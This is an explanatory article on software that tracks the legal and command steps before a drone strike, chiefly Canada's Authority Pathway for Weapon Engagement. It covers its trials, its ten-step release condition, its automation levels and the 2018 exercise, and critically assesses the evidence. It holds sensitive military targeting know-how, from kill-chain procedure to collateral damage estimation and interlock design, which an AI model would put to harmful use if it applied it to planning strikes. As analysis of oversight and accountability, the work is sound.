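# Authority pathways: software that checks the required steps before a weapon is fired

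## How a strike is authorised, and where software enters

An authority pathway is software that lists the steps and permissions a military crew needs before it fires a weapon, and tracks whether each one is complete. The name comes from the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement, which Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's research agency, designed for drone crews. In lower case, the term covers any software that does the same job. Some versions only show the crew which steps are complete, while others prevent the weapon from firing until all of them are.

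The required steps predate the software that checks them. Before most planned attacks, armed forces require somebody to identify the target, somebody to estimate the harm to civilians and somebody senior to approve the strike. In drone operations, these people are spread out. The pilot may be in Nevada, the troops asking for help on another continent and the general who approves the strike in a third place, and much of their communication is by radio and typed chat. This makes it easy for one person to believe mistakenly that another has finished a check.

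### Law, orders and estimates

An engagement runs from selecting a target to releasing a weapon at it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, describes it as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack, or a "kill chain" in military slang. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) uses "engagement" more narrowly, for the action against the target itself.

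International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict; many military documents call it the law of armed conflict. Three of its principles bear directly on an engagement:

- Distinction: a force may direct attacks only at combatants and other military objectives, never at civilian objects or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: a force may not attack if the civilian harm it expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates.
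- Precaution: a force must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders stating when and how a force may use weapons. Commanders and governments write them for a particular operation and can change them, whereas the law binds a force whatever its orders. NATO's targeting guidance may be stricter than IHL, for policy or other reasons, but never looser, so it can forbid a lawful strike. For example, the alliance keeps a list of "restricted" targets, which are valid military targets that a commander has decided to spare, or to hit only at certain times or in certain ways. A strike that complies with orders may still be unlawful, so even when the expected civilian harm is within the level that headquarters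 has approved in advance, the commander must decide whether it would be excessive for that particular target.

Positive identification (PID) is the determination, to a standard set by the force, that the observed object is the intended lawful target. NATO asks for "reasonable certainty" about what the object does and where it is. For targets that call for an immediate response, the commander of the operation sets the minimum standard, and may want several sensors or sources to agree before approving a strike in a place such as a city.

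A collateral damage estimate (CDE) is a forecast of the harm a strike would do to civilians and civilian objects. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015, since replaced by a 2018 edition) divides the work into five levels. The first four are an initial check, the general effects of precision weapons, the choice of weapon for the particular target, and a refined analysis. In the fifth, analysts estimate casualties using tables of population density. The whole method depends on other tables, which give each weapon's "collateral effects radius".

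The no-strike list records the places and things that international law or policy requires a force to treat as protected. In the United States, the regional commands keep these lists. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplies data on religious, cultural, educational, diplomatic and humanitarian sites, and its medical intelligence centre supplies data on hospitals. A place can lose its protection, but someone has to establish that this has happened.

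The tasking authority is the person or headquarters outside the crew that grants or refuses permission to strike. NATO calls this power "target engagement authority" and wants commanders to delegate it to the lowest practical level, with limits that depend on the kind of target and the expected civilian harm. A nation that lends its aircraft to the alliance can keep the right to approve their targets, so a crew may need permission from both a NATO commander and its own government's representative.

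### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

*Cleared hot*, a US Air Force article by Thompson from the years when the service flew both the Predator drone and the larger Reaper, describes how these pieces fit together. In a deliberate strike, planners nominate and vet the target, choose the weapon and assess the risk to civilians before the aircraft takes off. Most strikes by the wing Thompson describes are dynamic, meaning the target appears or becomes urgent while the aircraft is already in the air. Crews have the most to keep track of in dynamic strikes, which NATO divides into seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

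When a Reaper crew watches a road near friendly troops, the pilot commands the aircraft and the sensor operator runs the camera and the laser. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* describes a third member of American crews, the mission intelligence coordinator. Other specialists work from elsewhere. Britain's Royal Air Force gives much of the interpretation to an imagery analyst. According to Forces News' *The Reaper drone and the analyst behind the RAF's lethal unmanned aerial weapon*, the sensor operator's material goes to the analyst, who determines the target and passes the information to the people who will decide. The ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross) points out that targeting decisions draw on the operational context and intelligence from other sources as well as the picture on the screen.

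If the crew finds a truck that looks like a weapons carrier, specialists fix its position, make a first assessment of the risk, and guess how long the opportunity will last. Tracking then continues until the strike is over, to keep the truck in view, maintain the identification, and learn how civilians move around the area.

The pilot reports the target to a joint terminal attack controller, who directs air attacks on behalf of the troops on the ground. The controller takes it to the ground force commander. In Thompson's account, a targeteer then works on the collateral damage estimate, and a judge advocate (a military lawyer) checks proportionality and the other legal requirements. The lawyer advises, but NATO doctrine explicitly states that the commander remains responsible for the decision. If the commander is satisfied that the target is valid and the expected harm acceptable, the request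 goes up to the first one-star general in the chain of command, who is the tasking authority for this strike.

Approval then travels back down. The controller passes the pilot a "nine-line", a standard attack brief, and the pilot tells the sensor operator how the attack will go. The controller gives clearance, the crew runs through its checklists and the pilot squeezes the trigger. The sensor operator keeps the laser on the truck, because the Hellfire missile steers towards the laser spot. The process from identification to strike takes anything from a few minutes to several hours.

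Before release, the controller can stop the strike by calling an abort, and the crew resets and waits until the legal or civilian-harm requirements are met. After release, the controller can still withdraw permission by ordering the sensor operator to move the laser spot to empty ground, which redirects the missile there.

After the missile hits, the force looks for anything it can exploit and then assesses the result. In NATO, intelligence staff judge the physical and functional damage, while certified analysts determine the actual harm to civilians and compare it with the earlier estimate. The assessment also informs any decision to strike again.

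The sequence does not apply to every shot. NATO's procedures do not cover close combat or limit self-defence, and the doctrine has a separate category, "combat engagement", for action so immediate that there is no time for deliberate or dynamic targeting. Software built around the full sequence needs a way to detect when the sequence does not apply.

### Display, advise, block

Software can enter this process in three quite different roles, and a single product may combine them.

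The software can display the status of each step. For example, the screen might show that identification is complete, the damage estimate is unfinished and the general has not yet answered. People do all the work and make all the judgments, and the display gives them a shared view of their progress.

Software can also advise on the content of a step, for example by calculating a collateral damage estimate or suggesting which rules apply or which weapon to use. Lattice, a command platform from the American company Anduril, breaks an operator's intent into tasks for a team of uncrewed vehicles. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* says that the AI proposes actions but does not authorise or carry out lethal force on its own. Military doctrine treated damage estimates in much the same way before such platforms existed. The French joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), calls its estimation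 method a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework", and NATO says that the method should aid the commander's judgment, not replace it.

The third role is to block weapon release through an interlock, a technical barrier that stays in place until stated conditions are met, such as permission being recorded. Some work describes a related arrangement in partly autonomous weapons, where the system performs one task in the sequence and then waits for a human to act before continuing.

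The labels matter most after a bad strike, such as a missile hitting a clinic. If the software only displayed the steps, the crew could have fired with a step incomplete, and investigators would want to know what was on the screen, whether it was up to date and why the crew went ahead. If the software advised, the crew may have followed every procedure and acted on a bad estimate. Investigators would then have to examine the model and its data, and whether the person who accepted the estimate had the time and information to challenge it. Under NATO's doctrine, using the estimation method does not relieve the commander of the duty of proportionality, so the commander cannot shift the blame to the program.

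If a weapon with an interlock fires, the system had registered every condition as satisfied, unless the interlock failed or somebody overrode it. Investigators would then look at who entered the inputs, on what evidence, and who chose the conditions. NATO already wants formal records of targeting decisions and the advice behind them, and a system that logs each entry would make it much easier to reconstruct how a decision was made.

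An interlock can also block a lawful shot. One pilot told Thompson of killing fighters who were attacking friendly troops from 15 metres away. If an interlock had held the missile back then because a form was incomplete or a data link had dropped, those troops could have died. Designers can add an override, but then the protection depends on who may use it and how readily they do. An interlock also works only at the moment of release. If a family walks into view when the missile is already in the air, their safety depends on a controller noticing them and a sensor operator moving the laser.

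### A completed step and a correct judgment

Software that tracks the required steps can usually establish from its own records that a crew completed positive identification. It can't test whether the truck they identified was carrying weapons, because that would take independent information about the truck, which it doesn't have.

A large share of the harm has come from this gap. Existing work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentified targets, and most of those misidentifications to human operators. In many of these cases, a crew asked by a checklist whether it had identified the target would probably have honestly answered yes, because somebody had identified one, but wrongly.

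Later steps are less likely to catch a misidentified target than their number suggests. The 2015 American instruction reworded the first of the basic questions in its damage-estimation method to reflect that identifying the target is not primarily the job of the analyst who makes the estimate. This division of labour is sensible, but it means an analyst can produce a flawless estimate of the harm from hitting a weapons truck that is in fact a water truck. The lawyer can ask for more intelligence, and the general can refuse to approve the strike, but both depend heavily on what the crew and the analysts have reported. Four steps marked complete on a screen may therefore look like separate checks even if they all rest on the same interpretation of one video feed.

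The damage estimate itself can also be wrong. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the American process in case it systematically underestimates civilian casualties in some kinds of strike and raises false concern about them in others. The passage presents this only as a possibility. If it were true, a crew could complete the step correctly every time and still get estimates that were consistently too low or too high for a given kind of strike.

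Recording a step as a tick also loses information. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions of targeting tend to treat the required certainty as a fixed threshold, at which an attacker is "certain enough". A box marked complete likewise records that the crew met the threshold, but not how certain they were or why, unless the software is designed to record that too. Allies also disagree on where the threshold is. Under NATO doctrine, a normally civilian object is presumed, in case of doubt, not to be contributing to military action. The United States entered a formal reservation, on the ground that customary law contains no such presumption. Two crews with the same doubts about the same building could therefore complete the step differently, each correctly applying its own government's view.

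An identification can also go out of date. One that was right at ten o'clock may be wrong at ten past if the truck has driven behind a market and a similar one has come out. The identification step stays marked as complete until a person or part of the software withdraws it.

This would matter less if people treated the screen as a record of what colleagues had done and kept checking for themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine indicates, or to miss what it does not flag, instead of checking. A crew with this bias could take a completed identification step as evidence about the truck itself, or the absence of a warning as a sign that nobody is standing next to the truck.

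## Canada's Authority Pathway: the trial behind it and how it works

The Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement (APWE) grew out of a simulator trial that Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC) ran in January 2015. Two crews flew the same imaginary drone mission, and one of them struck a target without considering the rules of engagement or the law. Participants suggested a shared screen that would show which permissions a strike required and which the crew already had, and DRDC's researchers then designed one.

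Canada was then planning to buy a long-endurance drone for surveillance at home and abroad that could also carry out precision strikes. DRDC had to advise on the ground control station, crew training and how to certify the station as airworthy. The directorate responsible for certification had no standards for this. DRDC worked with the US Air Force Research Laboratory to extend an American simulator into a test-bed called TIGER, which seats a crew of six. The pilot flies the aircraft and normally commands the crew, and a payload operator runs the sensors. Two imagery specialists watch the video, and two electronic warfare specialists handle intercepted radio traffic. In each pair, one analyses the material and the other reports on it.

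### Two crews over a coastal city

Ten Canadian service members filled the twelve seats in the two crews, with an imagery specialist and an electronic warfare specialist each serving in both. All had at least a year's operational experience in their roles. They had one day's training on the simulator, and each crew flew a practice scenario.

The mission, "Objective Titan", took place in a coastal city where insurgents were preparing to attack a Canadian consulate from a nearby residential area. The crew first had to find the insurgents' leader by watching the area and listening to radio traffic, and decide when it knew enough to send in a ground force. The crew then watched the force's convoy route for roadside bombs and answered a call for direct fire from the controller travelling with the convoy. Finally, insurgents ambushed the convoy and the crew had to supply a targeting solution for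 a CF-18 fighter. The briefing included the rules of engagement and a warning that any strike in the city carried a high risk of collateral damage.

One expert on drone operations took notes and rated both crews from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Ten items covered the crew's response to particular events in the scenario, and five covered teamwork: communication, monitoring, coordination, cross-checking and conflict resolution.

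Crew A scored respectably on the tasks, with fair or good ratings on eight of the ten items. It rated poor on its use of electronic warfare tools for targeting and on the accuracy of its reports about combat results and collateral effects. Its teamwork was worse, with poor or very poor marks for monitoring, coordination and conflict resolution. Its most serious failure, recorded in the expert's notes, was that it did not consider the rules of engagement or the law of armed conflict, and struck a target without checking for collateral damage beforehand or assessing the damage afterwards. At another point, it kept its camera on the CF-18's target while insurgents attacked the convoy it was supposed to watch.

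Crew B was slow to supply its targeting solution and positioned the aircraft badly, but the solution was very accurate and the crew worked well together. The expert found that both crews had gaps in their knowledge of doctrine, but reported a skipped strike procedure only for Crew A.

Several things may have contributed. The pilots came from a non-combat unit and had never had to command a crew, so they did not take charge, and their colleagues left them out of important discussions. The crew coordinated mostly in pairs: the pilot with the payload operator, the two imagery specialists with each other, and the two electronic warfare specialists with each other. The training had not covered standard tactical phrases, which led to confusion. The pilots also did not know the simulated aircraft well enough to plan ahead while flying it.

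### Software or better training?

The trial shows that experienced people who have the rules in their briefing can still carry out a strike without checking for collateral damage. It can't show how often this happens. There were only two crews, and a single expert rated them. The crews also shared two members, so whichever flew second included two people who had already been through the mission. People may also behave differently in a simulator, where a mistake kills nobody.

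Later accounts by the designers make the evidence sound stronger than the first report did. In 2017 they wrote that crew members did not consider the rules when engaging targets, but did not mention that the first report described this failure in only one crew. A still later account refers to mission failure in "a few trials" but cites only the report on the 2015 trial.

The trial also doesn't show whether software was the right remedy. The expert recommended teaching doctrine, tactics and crew procedures before any further trials. Such training addresses the diagnosed problem at least as well as a new screen does, because a crew that doesn't know why it must estimate collateral damage mainly needs to be taught the reason. A pilot who had practised commanding a crew might also have stopped Crew A's strike without new software.

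The argument for a display is that a crew can't learn from training what has happened in a particular engagement. A well-trained payload operator may know that a strike needs two approvals but wrongly believe that the second has arrived. A shared screen can correct that mistake, provided its information is right. Training and a display are compatible, and the designers later described the APWE as an aid to both doctrine training and decisions. DRDC would have had to compare crews with better training, crews with the display and crews with both to find out how much each contributes, but the 2015 trial had no such groups.

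DRDC did develop training on the same simulator, but for a different problem. *Development of a training tool for enhancing operator sustained attention* (Arrabito, 2018) describes progress on a tool for people who must monitor a drone's sensor displays for long periods. The tool might help a crew keep a target in view, but it doesn't teach the rules for attacking one.

### The ten steps

The pathway begins once the crew has detected and located a person of interest and decided to keep watching them as a potential target. The steps below are in the designers' order, with each notification and its accompanying request counted as separate steps.

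1. The crew completes a checklist for positive identification (PID).
2. It notifies the tasking authority.
3. It requests authorisation for a "kinetic response", meaning the use of force against this target.
4. It makes a collateral damage estimate (CDE).
5. At the same time, it plans the weapon engagement.
6. It notifies the tasking authority that it is ready to engage.
7. It requests authorisation to release the weapon.
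8. It points the laser at the target, if the weapon needs one.
9. It releases the weapon.
10. Throughout all of this, it keeps continuous eyes on the target.

The designers based their work mainly on a "pattern of life" mission, in which a crew watches a place for a long time to learn who comes and goes. Engagements on these missions can take many minutes or even hours, which leaves time for two separate requests.

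The tasking authority answers a different question at each request. At the first, the crew has identified somebody and asks whether it may use force against them. Nobody has yet estimated the harm to civilians, so approval can't mean that the expected harm is acceptable. By the second request, the crew has an estimate and a plan, and the tasking authority can judge the use of a particular weapon at a particular place. Splitting the decision saves the crew from planning a strike that headquarters would never allow. It also creates a risk that a busy officer will treat the second request as a formality because the important decision seems already made.

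Running the damage estimate and the weapon planning in parallel saves time too, but each depends on the other. If the planner switches to a larger bomb, the estimate for the smaller one no longer applies. The crew then has to redo step 4, even if the screen shows it as complete.

The expert had criticised Crew A for omitting both the check for collateral damage and the damage assessment after the strike. The pathway's ten steps include the check but not the assessment, although the designers say that the assessment follows weapon release.

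### Screens, checklists and refusals

The 2016 concept was a board of coloured blocks, one for each step, made large so that a crew could read them from across the room. A block was green if its step was complete or ready and red if it awaited action or permission. The most recently completed block pulsed to help people find the next one quickly. By 2017 the designers had replaced red with orange and given each kind of user a separate view.

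| View | User | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared status | Everyone | See which steps are complete, without changing anything |
| Crew | Payload operator, imagery and electronic warfare specialists | Open the details of a step, work on checklists, ask colleagues to act, set reminders |
| Crew commander | Normally the pilot | Do all of this, confirm checklists and send requests to the tasking authority |
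| Tasking authority | The tasking authority, or somebody playing the role in an experiment | Read the status and checklists, grant or deny requests, flag problems |
| Experimenter | Researchers | Mark events and add comments for later review |

This division addresses one of the problems in the 2015 trial, where the pilots stayed out of the discussion. The pilot must confirm each checklist and send each request before a strike can go ahead, so they can't easily stay out of it. But the software can't make the pilot read the checklist carefully.

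Before a request reaches the tasking authority, the pilot can return an incomplete checklist to the crew and explain what is missing. The tasking authority can also refuse a request. For example, a crew might identify a man in a courtyard and ask for permission to use force, but not explain in the PID checklist how it ruled out a second man of similar build. The tasking authority can deny the request, flag that item as inadequate and tell the crew what to do about it. The crew sees the reason on its own screens, goes back to the video, amends the checklist and submits it again. An approval can also include further guidance.

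The Authority Pathway keeps the reason for a refusal attached to the step that was refused. Over radio or chat, a refusal can easily reach only the person who asked, or scroll out of sight before the imagery analyst reads it. If every step is complete but the target is the wrong man, the tasking authority may still find nothing to flag.

The 2016 concept also timestamps each completed step so investigators can compare it with chat messages, images and intercepted radio traffic. The 2017 design adds recording and replay, and lets an experimenter mark events such as the crew losing sight of the target and finding it again. The designers hoped to add physiological measurements of the crew later, so reviewers could see what state an operator was in when a step went wrong.

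### When the mission changes

A fixed checklist would suit only some missions. A crew may spend the morning observing a compound and then receive an urgent call from troops under fire, which brings different procedures and rules. The crew's role can also change from firing its own weapon to only holding the laser on a target while another aircraft fires.

The designers therefore planned a template for each type of mission. If troops come under fire during a pattern-of-life mission, the software replaces the current pathway with one that lists the rules and steps for the new situation. The software can detect the new situation from sensor data and the command systems, or the crew can switch pathways by hand. Either way, the screen changes to inform the crew of the switch.

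This could save a lot of time, because finding every relevant rule is slow and a crew under pressure may miss one. But the software has to choose the right template. If it wrongly concludes that troops are under fire, the crew may follow the wrong procedure, and if it misses a real emergency, they may wait for approvals that the urgent procedure doesn't require. Somebody also has to enter the rules in advance and update them whenever a commander issues new ones.

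The designers don't explain what happens to the steps a crew has already completed when the template changes. A PID from the morning may still be valid if the target is the same person, but a damage estimate probably won't be, because the place, the weapon and the people nearby are likely to have changed.

### How much of the work the software does

To decide what to automate, the researchers drew "decision ladders", which are diagrams of what a person needs to know and work out to reach a decision. The left side of a ladder covers analyzing the situation, the top covers interpretation and value judgments, and the right side covers planning and carrying out the decision. The researchers identified 19 ladders for the ten steps, since one step can contain several decisions.

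They then described the automation using a six-level scale called PACT (Pilot Authority and Control of Tasks), which came from research on future crewed military aircraft:

- Level 0: the human does the task without help.
- Level 1: the computer advises only when the human asks.
- Level 2: the computer offers information or advice without waiting for a request.
- Level 3: the computer proposes an action and carries it out only if the human authorises it.
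- Level 4: the computer acts unless the human stops it.
- Level 5: the computer has full authority over the task.

The designers' worked example is deciding whether a target area is free of friendly forces and "neutrals", a term that includes civilians. They derived ten features from the ladder for this task. Four make the operator more aware of people near the target, including one that gathers and processes data from other systems in the background and one that plots the results on a map. Two more support the decision itself. All six are at level 2, so the software can warn that somebody may be in the area, but the operator must decide whether it is clear.

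The other four features are at level 3. The software works out possible next moves, displays a checklist for engaging the target, asks the operator to confirm any change in settings, and can execute a strategy that complies with the rules once the operator has authorised it. The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters when a distracted operator does nothing, because at level 3 the action doesn't go ahead.

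The same map is probably better at showing friendly troops than civilians. Troops often report their positions through the command system, so the software can plot them even when the camera can't see them, but a family inside a house sends no such report. An empty map may therefore be fairly good evidence that no friendly patrol is nearby, but very poor evidence that a house is empty. An operator who has seen the map work well for troops could easily forget this difference.

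The designers considered damage estimation a strong candidate for automation because it is mostly analysis, but they thought weapon release should probably remain a human responsibility for the foreseeable future. They said that one of their two main aims, sharing awareness of the situation, fits the analysis on the left side of the ladder, and the other, ensuring that crews follow procedures, fits the execution on the right. That leaves the value judgments at the top, including whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable, largely to people.

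### The release condition, and a lost target

If the pathway acts as an interlock, it needs a rule for when the weapon may fire. The ten steps amount to the following condition, with each notification folded into its request:

**R = P ∧ A₁ ∧ C ∧ W ∧ A₂ ∧ (L ∨ ¬N) ∧ E**

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". R is true when release is permitted. P means the crew has completed and confirmed the PID checklist. A₁ means the tasking authority has approved a kinetic response. C means the damage estimate is complete, and W means the weapon plan is complete. A₂ means the tasking authority has approved release. N means the weapon needs a laser and L means the laser is on the target, so the bracket is true if the laser is on the target or not needed. E means the crew has eyes on the target.

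Because "and" joins the terms, one false term prevents release. A missing damage estimate or a lost target would block it even if the identification were excellent and a general had approved. The condition doesn't specify the order of events, so software would also have to check, for example, that the tasking authority saw the damage estimate before approving release.

The last term, E, could mean either that the crew can see the target at the moment of release or that the crew has kept it in view continuously since identifying it.

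At 14:00 a crew completes the PID checklist for a man in a grey jacket, and at 14:04 the tasking authority approves a kinetic response. At 14:07 the man walks into a covered market. At 14:11 a man in a grey jacket comes out on the far side, and the crew follows him. The crew completes the damage estimate and the weapon plan by 14:20. At 14:23, with the laser on this man, the tasking authority approves release.

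If E refers only to the present, every term is now true and the weapon can fire, even though nobody has confirmed that the man who came out is the man who went in. If E requires an unbroken view since 14:00, E is false and the crew can't fire until they identify the man again.

The designers call continuous eyes on target a required activity throughout the engagement, which favours the stricter reading. But their published accounts don't say that losing the target cancels the PID or the first approval. They clearly expected crews to lose targets sometimes, because their example of an experimenter's note describes a moment when eyes on target "were lost and then regained". In that example, a researcher records the gap for later review, and the description doesn't mention the earlier steps being reset to incomplete.

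Such a rule could go in the APWE prototype's "state machine", a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them under set conditions. A designer could add a transition from "target lost" back to "identification required". The first approval should then lapse too, because the tasking authority approved force against the man the crew had identified. The crew would also need to check whether the damage estimate applies to the new location.

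Repeating the identification takes time, and the delay may be excessive after a brief interruption. If a lone truck passes behind a single tree on an empty road, most crews could reasonably conclude that the same truck has emerged. As a compromise, the software could mark the identification as doubtful after any gap and require the pilot either to confirm it with a reason or to repeat it. The second request could then show the gap to the tasking authority, who would otherwise see only completed steps.

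### Does it block the weapon?

The designers' accounts differ on whether the APWE is an interlock. Their 2016 concept said the system would be unable to fire without the necessary confirmations. The 2017 design is much more detailed, but it mainly describes displays, checklists and requests and doesn't repeat that statement. A 2022 article again says the weapon cannot be released until the APWE has completed every step successfully.

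The 2017 design may simply have left out the interlock. Its position that weapon release should remain a human responsibility is compatible with an interlock, which can prevent a person from firing too early without ever firing the weapon itself. Still, the document with the fullest explanation of how the software works has the least detail on how it would stop a weapon.

The later accounts also leave unclear whether the software only advises or can itself block a launch. The 2022 article describes software that advises whether a strike complies with the law and the rules before human authorities decide. Another account, written after an international exercise in 2018, says that the APWE will refuse to launch a lethal weapon if the strike fails its checks, and will suggest an alternative, such as a non-lethal response, so that the tasking authority can "alter or stop the launch". But if the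 software had already refused, there would be no launch for the tasking authority to stop. The passage makes more sense if the software recommends a refusal and a person carries it out, but the designers don't say whether it works this way.

They also don't describe an override or what happens if the data link to the tasking authority fails after the second approval.

An interlock on the drone would not cover every strike the crew takes part in. In the last part of the 2015 scenario, the crew supplied a targeting solution for a CF-18, whose own pilot would release the weapon. The APWE could show that the damage estimate was missing, but it could not block the fighter's bomb release unless the two aircraft shared the same system.

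### The drawbacks the designers listed

The designers acknowledged that alerts can help a crew react quickly, but that too many lights and sounds would leave it unable to respond to them all. The APWE could easily cause this problem, since the 19 decision ladders produce many possible cues and each probably looks useful on its own.

They also warned of automation bias, particularly that a crew used to receiving a cue for an event may hesitate to recognise that event when no cue appears.

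Checklists carry a similar risk over a longer period. Crews may come to rely on the system for their knowledge of procedure, then struggle if it fails or if they face a situation it doesn't cover. The software arose from gaps in doctrinal knowledge, but it could help a crew like Crew A follow the correct steps for years without learning them, and an observer wouldn't see the problem until the system failed.

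The designers said the system might not be available in some settings, such as multinational task forces and exercises. A Canadian crew lent to a coalition might have to work by radio and chat under another country's procedures, with less practice than crews had before the software existed. Regular training without the APWE would reduce this risk, which is another reason the software should not replace the instruction that the expert recommended in 2015.

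Finally, the system may be too slow when a crew needs an answer almost instantly. Structured requests suit a pattern-of-life mission, where the tasking authority has time to inspect a checklist and send it back. The designers accepted that radio and chat may work better for some urgent targets, and mentioned that software support could be added to existing chat systems. In 2017, they expected the shared display to improve a crew's awareness of the engagement, but they had not yet tested this and left it to a future trial.

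## The 2018 exercise: how users rated the Canadian system

The next published test of the APWE took place in Australia in November 2018. A single operator directed a mixed fleet of air, land and sea vehicles, whereas the APWE was designed for drone missions in which a crew of six flew one aircraft. Seven military experts tried the system, and four named the APWE among its three main strengths. The evaluators couldn't tell whether the APWE had made decisions faster or more accurate, because they had no way to separate its effect from that of the other software.

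### One operator, seventeen vehicles

Autonomous Warrior 2018 ran from 5 to 23 November around Jervis Bay, on Australia's south-east coast. According to SLDinfo's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2019), it combined an industry exhibition, scientific trials and practice with uncrewed systems that the Australian navy and army already used. *The future of unmanned operations demonstrated at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2018), from the Australian government's Defence Science and Technology Group, called it the largest such activity Western allies had ever held.

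The APWE was part of the scientific trials of a defence research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The trials centred on a control system called Allied IMPACT, or AIM. AIM combines technology from the partner nations so that one person can control several vehicles, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Autonomous Warrior gets underway at Jervis Bay*. *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory participates in the latest unmanned systems military*, from Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, lists arms smuggling and mine countermeasures among the planned missions.

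*Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019), the Australian organisers' account, reports that a single operator managed 17 vehicles, six real and the rest simulated. It also reports that AIM had 22 components from 14 organisations in all five countries. The APWE's designers count only four countries: Australia, Britain and the United States, whose technologies made up AIM, and Canada, which added the APWE.

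When the operator wanted to act against a target, AIM identified which vehicles could do it. The APWE followed this planning and tracked each vehicle's capabilities. It automatically produced a collateral damage estimate and checked whether any restriction ruled out the intended effect, lethal or non-lethal. If the estimate failed the check, the APWE stopped the engagement. One expert said it "doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission", which suggests the exercise version worked as an interlock, at least inside AIM.

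The designers describe the vehicle data that the software took from AIM, but not how it got the positions of civilians. A simulator can supply every civilian's position, but in a real town somebody would have to locate the civilians.

The exercise also did little to test the APWE's original purpose, which was to keep a whole crew informed, because only one person sat at the controls. The designers don't say who played the tasking authority or how often that person refused a request.

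### What the seven experts did

The experts came from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. The designers describe them as trained military specialists but don't give their ranks, their experience approving strikes or how many already knew the APWE.

In six live trials, the experts watched an experienced AIM operator direct real and simulated vehicles through three scenarios: stopping smugglers, protecting a military unit and responding to an attack on a base. They recorded their observations during the trials and discussed them with the evaluators afterwards. In seven further trials, the experts took turns as the operator, using only simulated vehicles. Each of these trials lasted an hour and contained 35 tasks, in a scenario where intruders tried to enter and attack a protected site.

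Each expert filled in a questionnaire about trust twice, once after operating the system and again at the end of the exercise. The experts rated AIM as a whole from 1 (low) to 7 (high) on reliability, dependability, predictability, availability, resilience, safety and security. The designers acknowledge that the exercise was too complex to assess each technology on each measure, and they publish no numerical score for the APWE.

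Their evidence about the APWE therefore consists of comments from questionnaires and debriefings, plus the count of four experts out of seven. The experts called it "very easy to use" and "logical and assuring", and said it prompted the operator on what to do next. One described himself as a "massive fan". Another considered it the most trustworthy part of AIM because it improved situation awareness and reduced workload and the potential for human error.

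Four of the seven experts named the APWE. If each had picked three of the 22 components at random, only about one would have. The comparison is rough, because an operator may never notice some components and the experts may have named strengths that weren't components. Still, the APWE clearly stood out to several people who had a lot of other new software to look at.

### Opinions and measurements

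The evaluators' measurements were for AIM as a whole. Pongracic and colleagues report that operators completed more than 92% of the mission on average. Operators took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder and 69 seconds to answer a commander's question, and more than 95% of their answers were correct. Their workload was acceptable, although they dropped some less important tasks, and the organisers rated their situation awareness as high.

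None of these figures shows what the APWE contributed, because the published accounts describe no comparison run without it. The time to respond to an intruder also differs from the time needed to get a strike approved. The organisers listed "weapon engagement accuracy" as a measure, and it would have been the most relevant, but their presentation gives no result for it.

The praise for the APWE is therefore hard to translate into effects:

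- **"Most trustworthy."** One expert was comparing the APWE with the rest of a prototype. The organisers report that trust in AIM "varied somewhat", probably because the system was immature or the experts didn't fully understand it. The best part of an immature system may still not be good enough for real strikes.
- **Less stress.** An expert said that the APWE "takes a lot of stress away from the operator". This is plausible, since the software tracked the steps and made the damage estimate. But an operator may feel relaxed because the estimate is sound or because he has stopped checking it, and a comment about stress can't distinguish the two.
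- **Fewer potential errors.** If the interlock works, it should prevent an operator from firing before permission arrives, and engineers can test that without asking anybody's opinion. Whether operators also attack the wrong target less often is a separate question, and the published results don't answer it.
- **Prevented casualties.** This comment can only refer to imaginary casualties. It would mean more if the evaluators had reported how many there were with and without the APWE.

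The designers write that the APWE reduces engagement times and errors, but they give no figures for either. They also don't report whether military lawyers reviewed the simulated engagements, so the exercise provides no evidence that the APWE made more of them lawful.

The claims became broader when the designers retold them. Their 2021 account says four of the seven experts named the APWE as a top-three strength. A 2022 article says only that "military participants" named it as one, and presents the "most trustworthy" comment as a result of the evaluation. A reader who saw only the later article could easily think the whole group had agreed.

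Researchers could learn more by giving the same scenarios to two similar groups of operators, only one of which used the APWE. They could time each approval and count strikes made without permission, strikes on the wrong target and lawful strikes that the software wrongly blocked. A lawyer who didn't know which operators had used the APWE could then judge the decisions.

### Seven characteristics meant to earn trust

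The designers present the experts' praise as support for IMPACTS, their model of what makes people trust an autonomous system. (The model is unrelated to IMPACT, the American control system after which AIM was named.) The letters of IMPACTS stand for seven characteristics, and the designers matched each to features of the APWE.

| Characteristic | What it requires | APWE feature meant to provide it |
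|---|---|---|
| Intention | People and software know each other's goals | The display shows the next step, and users can share what they intend to do |
| Measurability | People can observe and check what the software does | Users can compare information across several views, and the tasking authority can inspect checklists |
| Performance | The software works reliably and predictably | The status board tracks the steps consistently and helps prevent a strike without permission |
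| Adaptivity | The software adjusts to the user and the situation | Checklists change with the mission, and each role has its own view |
| Communication | Information flows both ways | The crew sends requests, and the tasking authority replies with decisions and guidance |
| Transparency | People can see what is happening and why | The board shows which step has stalled or why a request failed |
| Security | The system withstands accidents and attacks | The software checks a planned strike against stored rules and can refuse it |

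Most of these are sensible aims, but the last match is weak. Checking a strike against the rules may catch an honest mistake. The designers say it also protects against deliberate cyber-attacks, but an attacker who changed a hospital's location in the data could get an unlawful strike through the check. Protecting the data takes other measures, which the designers discuss in general terms but don't describe for the APWE.

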